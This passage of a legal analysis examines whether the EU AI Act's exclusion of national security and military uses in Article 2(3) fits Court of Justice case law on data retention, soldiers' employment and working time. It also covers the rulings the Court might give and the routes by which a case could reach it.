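Even then, an intelligence service would not always qualify. ECNL cites an argument by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her colleagues that it could count as a law enforcement authority. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined these authorities partly by their work against threats to public security. On that view, a service that helps investigate an ordinary drug gang is doing police work, and its software should meet the same rules as police software.

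### Does the exclusion contradict the 2020 rulings?

Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the exclusion contravenes earlier case law because Article 2(3) disregards the distinction between companies and the state that the Court drew in its 2020 data retention rulings. She regards the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which includes the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights and ranks above ordinary legislation. On this view the rulings override the Act, although she qualifies this with "arguably".

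The claim seems too strong, because only part of the Court's 2020 reasoning was about the treaties. The Court held that Article 4(2) TEU does not by itself exempt a national measure from an EU law that would otherwise apply, and EU legislators cannot change that. But the Court's distinction between companies and the state came from its interpretation of the ePrivacy Directive, and legislators can word a later law differently.

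The Court relied heavily on the directive's restriction clause, which mentions national security. The AI Act has no such clause. Its closest equivalent is the exception that lets police use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack. Since the Court counts terrorism as a threat to national security, a lawyer could argue that the Act must cover some national security work. But police also prevent attacks, so the exception makes sense even if the Act covers no national security work.

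Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", which directly addresses the Court's test of whether a company or the state is acting. When the Court explained why its 2006 ruling on airline passenger data was different, it accepted that a suitably worded exclusion can cover companies. It would have to abandon part of that explanation to hold that Article 2(3) does not cover them.

A stronger version of Vogiatzoglou's argument would be that the exclusion may violate people's fundamental rights under the Charter if it leaves them without protection against intrusive AI. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so it cannot extend EU law to a subject that EU law excludes.

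The Court applied this rule to the military in June 2026. Italy had suspended an army officer without pay for refusing a COVID-19 vaccination that was compulsory for the defence ministry's soldiers but not for its civilian staff. He relied on the EU's directive against discrimination at work and on the Charter's protection of human dignity and children's rights. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), the Court held that the directive's list of forbidden grounds is exhaustive and does not include membership of a profession. The Court also classed his scientific objections as opinions, not as a religious or philosophical belief. Without a link to EU law, there could be no breach of the Charter, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-522/24* (2026).

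Italy did not need a security exemption to win, because EU legislators had not regulated the matter and it therefore fell outside EU law. The same would be true of an AI system that neither the AI Act nor any other EU law covers.

The EU's legislators are always bound by the Charter, which is why the Court could annul the 2006 data retention directive. But that directive required companies to store everyone's records, whereas Article 2(3) imposes no obligations. A challenger would have to show that the Charter obliges the EU to regulate the AI that member states' intelligence services use, and Article 4(2) TEU is an obstacle to that argument.

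There is also an equality argument, because a person scanned by a given piece of software would have the Act's safeguards if the police were using it but not if an intelligence service was. The legislators could answer that the treaty itself treats national security differently from law and order.

### What the Court has left to the armed forces

The Court has accepted that EU law has limits in defence, and its cases about soldiers show where those limits lie. The cases concern jobs, conscription and working hours, but governments argued in them that the subject was theirs alone to decide, as they might argue about AI.

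Angela Sirdar was a British army chef who lost her post in defence cuts. In 1994 the Royal Marines, who were short of chefs, offered her a transfer, then withdrew the offer when they realised she was a woman. Britain, France and Portugal told the Court that decisions about combat effectiveness lay outside the treaty. The Court disagreed and applied the EU's directive on equal treatment. But it let Britain keep women out of the Marines, because the Marines are a small force that attacks first, and even their chefs have to fight as commandos.

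Germany lost its case a few months later. Tanja Kreil, who had trained in electronics, applied to maintain weapons electronics in the German army, which admitted women only to its medical and music services. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-285/98* (2000), explains that the ban was disproportionate because it covered almost every military post, whatever the work involved. The possibility that soldiers may have to use weapons did not justify the ban, since Germany already gave women in those two services basic weapons training.

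Alexander Dory then tried to use these judgments against conscription, arguing that if women could now serve under arms, Germany could no longer call up only men. In *Alexander Dory v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2003) (C-186/01), the Court repeated that EU law has no general exception for the armed forces. But this time it held that EU law does not govern a state's choices of military organisation for the defence of its territory or essential interests, and that conscription was such a choice. Conscription delayed men's careers, but according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-186/01* (2003), that effect could not force Germany to conscript women too or to abolish conscription.

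In *Sisters in Arms*, Trybus discusses all three rulings and concludes that EU law has a considerable impact on national defence law. The limit of that impact is not obvious, since hiring an electrician and calling up a conscript both determine who serves. The difference seems to be that an army hires volunteers in a labour market the EU regulates, while conscription is a way of organising defence that affects that market only incidentally.

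An army's decision to use targeting software looks much more like conscription than like a job offer, so the Court might have refused to apply the AI Act to weapons even without its military exclusion. Vogiatzoglou's criticism is therefore weakest for the army's own combat systems and strongest for companies, whose sales are ordinary market activity.

The most detailed ruling concerned B.K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army who spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty at his barracks. The ministry counted eight hours a day as working time. For the other hours it paid a stand-by allowance of 20% of his basic salary, and he claimed overtime. Slovenia, Germany, Spain, France and the Commission took part in the case (Van der Jeught, 2022, *The EU directive on working time and the military*).

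The Court held that Article 4(2) TEU does not exclude soldiers' working time from EU law, but that the rules must not hinder the armed forces' essential tasks. EU law must also take account of the threats each country faces, its international responsibilities and its geopolitical situation. The judges then divided military work by function, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021). The table combines the press release's account with the exact ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* reproduces.

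| What the soldier is doing | Do the EU's working time rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Administration, maintenance, repair, health care, public order and prosecution | Yes, except during a military operation or the preparation immediately before it |
| Initial training, operational training or an actual operation | No |
| Work so particular that staff cannot rotate in a way that meets the rules | No |
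| Work in exceptional events, if following all the rules would jeopardise measures to protect the public | No |
| Work for which a rota would inevitably harm military operations | No |

The Slovenian court had to decide whether the rules covered B.K.'s guard duty. Even if the rules applied, they did not stop the army from paying less for stand-by time than for actual surveillance.

If the Court divided the AI Act the same way, the Act would cover software that ranks applicants for a cleaning job at the barracks, but not battlefield planning software. However, the working time ruling depended on a clause that excludes armed forces' activities only if their special features "inevitably conflict" with the rules, and Article 2(3) has no such condition. Software that predicts when a tank will need repairs has a military purpose, even though the mechanic who repairs it has a right to rest under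 the working time rules. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the Court would look at each activity separately, but weaker evidence of where it would draw the line.

### Three possible rulings

The Court could declare part of Article 2(3) invalid, apply it as the governments understand it, or accept the text and interpret its limits strictly.

Partial invalidity is the least likely outcome. The Court would need a rule of primary law that forbids the EU to exclude companies, and the 2020 rulings do not contain one. Removing the words "regardless of the type of entity" would not help much, because the rest of the sentence defines the exclusion by purpose and would still cover a company that sells only to armies. The Court would have to add a limit that the legislators left out.

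The Court also has less reason to intervene than it did in 2020, because the ePrivacy Directive would still protect customers whose phone company had to run AI on their records.

The Court is also unlikely to accept a government's national security label without checking it. In the tax, customs and procurement cases it asked for evidence, and in the Austrian GDPR case it looked at what a parliamentary committee was doing rather than at the agency the committee was investigating. Even in Dory's case, the judges decided for themselves that conscription was a choice of military organisation.

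The record therefore favours the third ruling. Governments would win the argument that companies can benefit from the exclusion, but could still lose on the facts. Suppose a firm analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service, and the service lets the tax police search the results. The Court would probably accept that the Act does not cover the firm's work for the service, tell the national court to check what the tax police were doing, and hold that the Act covers their use.

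The Court would probably also apply the exclusion to a company with no government contract, though this is less certain. The second paragraph of Article 2(3) covers systems "placed on the market", which companies do when they look for customers. But the Court could borrow the word "entrusted" from the first paragraph and limit the exclusion to firms working for a state, which would preserve part of its old distinction.

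### What still binds an excluded system

EU privacy law covers companies that must store data or hand it over, even if the state then uses an excluded AI system to analyse the data. Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that EU data protection law applies whenever the data originally came from a company or the police. The Court has not gone that far, and its rulings on the duty to hand data over do not settle whether the law covers every later use by an intelligence service.

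The European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions apply too, and Vogiatzoglou points out that all EU members are parties to the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. In war, international humanitarian law governs how an army chooses its targets, whether or not it uses software.

These rules mostly give people rights against misuse, whereas the AI Act's high-risk requirements will make a developer show that its system is accurate and robust before selling it. Privacy law offers no substitute for those requirements for software that identifies vehicles in satellite images and handles no personal data.

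### How a case could reach the Court

Nobody can now bring a direct action to annul the Act, because the treaty's two-month limit has passed. A challenge to the validity of Article 2(3) would have to start in a national court, which would refer the question to the Court. Disputes about the article's meaning could start in several ways.

A regulator could begin such a case. The Commission and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). If an authority asked a camera company for its documents, the company could reply that it sells only to intelligence services, and the two could then litigate any fine. So far attention has been elsewhere. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, is about incidents at AI labs, not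 security agencies. National authorities may also hesitate to challenge their own government's intelligence service.

A competitor has a better motive to complain. A company that has paid to make its product comply may object if a rival avoids that cost by labelling its own product "national security only" and then sells it to the police. The company would know the market and could collect the rival's brochures. This route has worked before, as the Finnish turntable case began with an engineering firm's complaint about an army purchase.

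The Commission could sue a government that passed a law classifying ordinary police or border work as national security. It could start from its own guidelines, which state that police work always falls under the Act. But it would first need to learn of the practice, and after the Pegasus revelations it mostly left the matter to national authorities.

Secrecy is the main obstacle for affected people. Sirdar had a letter withdrawing her transfer, Kreil had a rejection, and B.K. had his payslip, so each knew what to challenge. Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence service's software may notice only that the police keep stopping her. Nobody has to tell her about the software, and a judge cannot refer a question about software that nobody has shown to exist. The human rights court in Strasbourg did not require proof of surveillance in the Polish case, but it does not interpret the AI Act.

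The first case may therefore come from someone who knows that a defence ministry has made a decision about them, such as a rejected applicant for a civilian post. Such a case would take time, because the high-risk rules on recruitment do not apply until December 2027. A leak or a parliamentary inquiry could produce a case sooner, as disclosures did in the British data case, especially if the leak or inquiry revealed a practice that the Act already bans.

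The AI Act cases that have reached the Court have nothing to do with security. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two, both of which ask about Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. The Sofia District Court sent both:

- **Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24).** A mobile phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The court wants to know whether the customer may learn how an algorithm calculated them, and whether a judge can demand the source code. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, none about Article 2(3).
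- **DZI (C-245/25).** Two insurers are in a dispute in which an expert prepared his report with the help of software. None of the ten questions in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, concerns Article 2(3) either.

One question in the insurance case could still matter. The Bulgarian court asks whether a judge may refer questions about parts of an EU regulation that do not apply yet. If the Court allows this, a national judge could ask how Article 2(3) affects the high-risk rules before they apply, for instance when a police force orders a system that its supplier has labelled a national security product.
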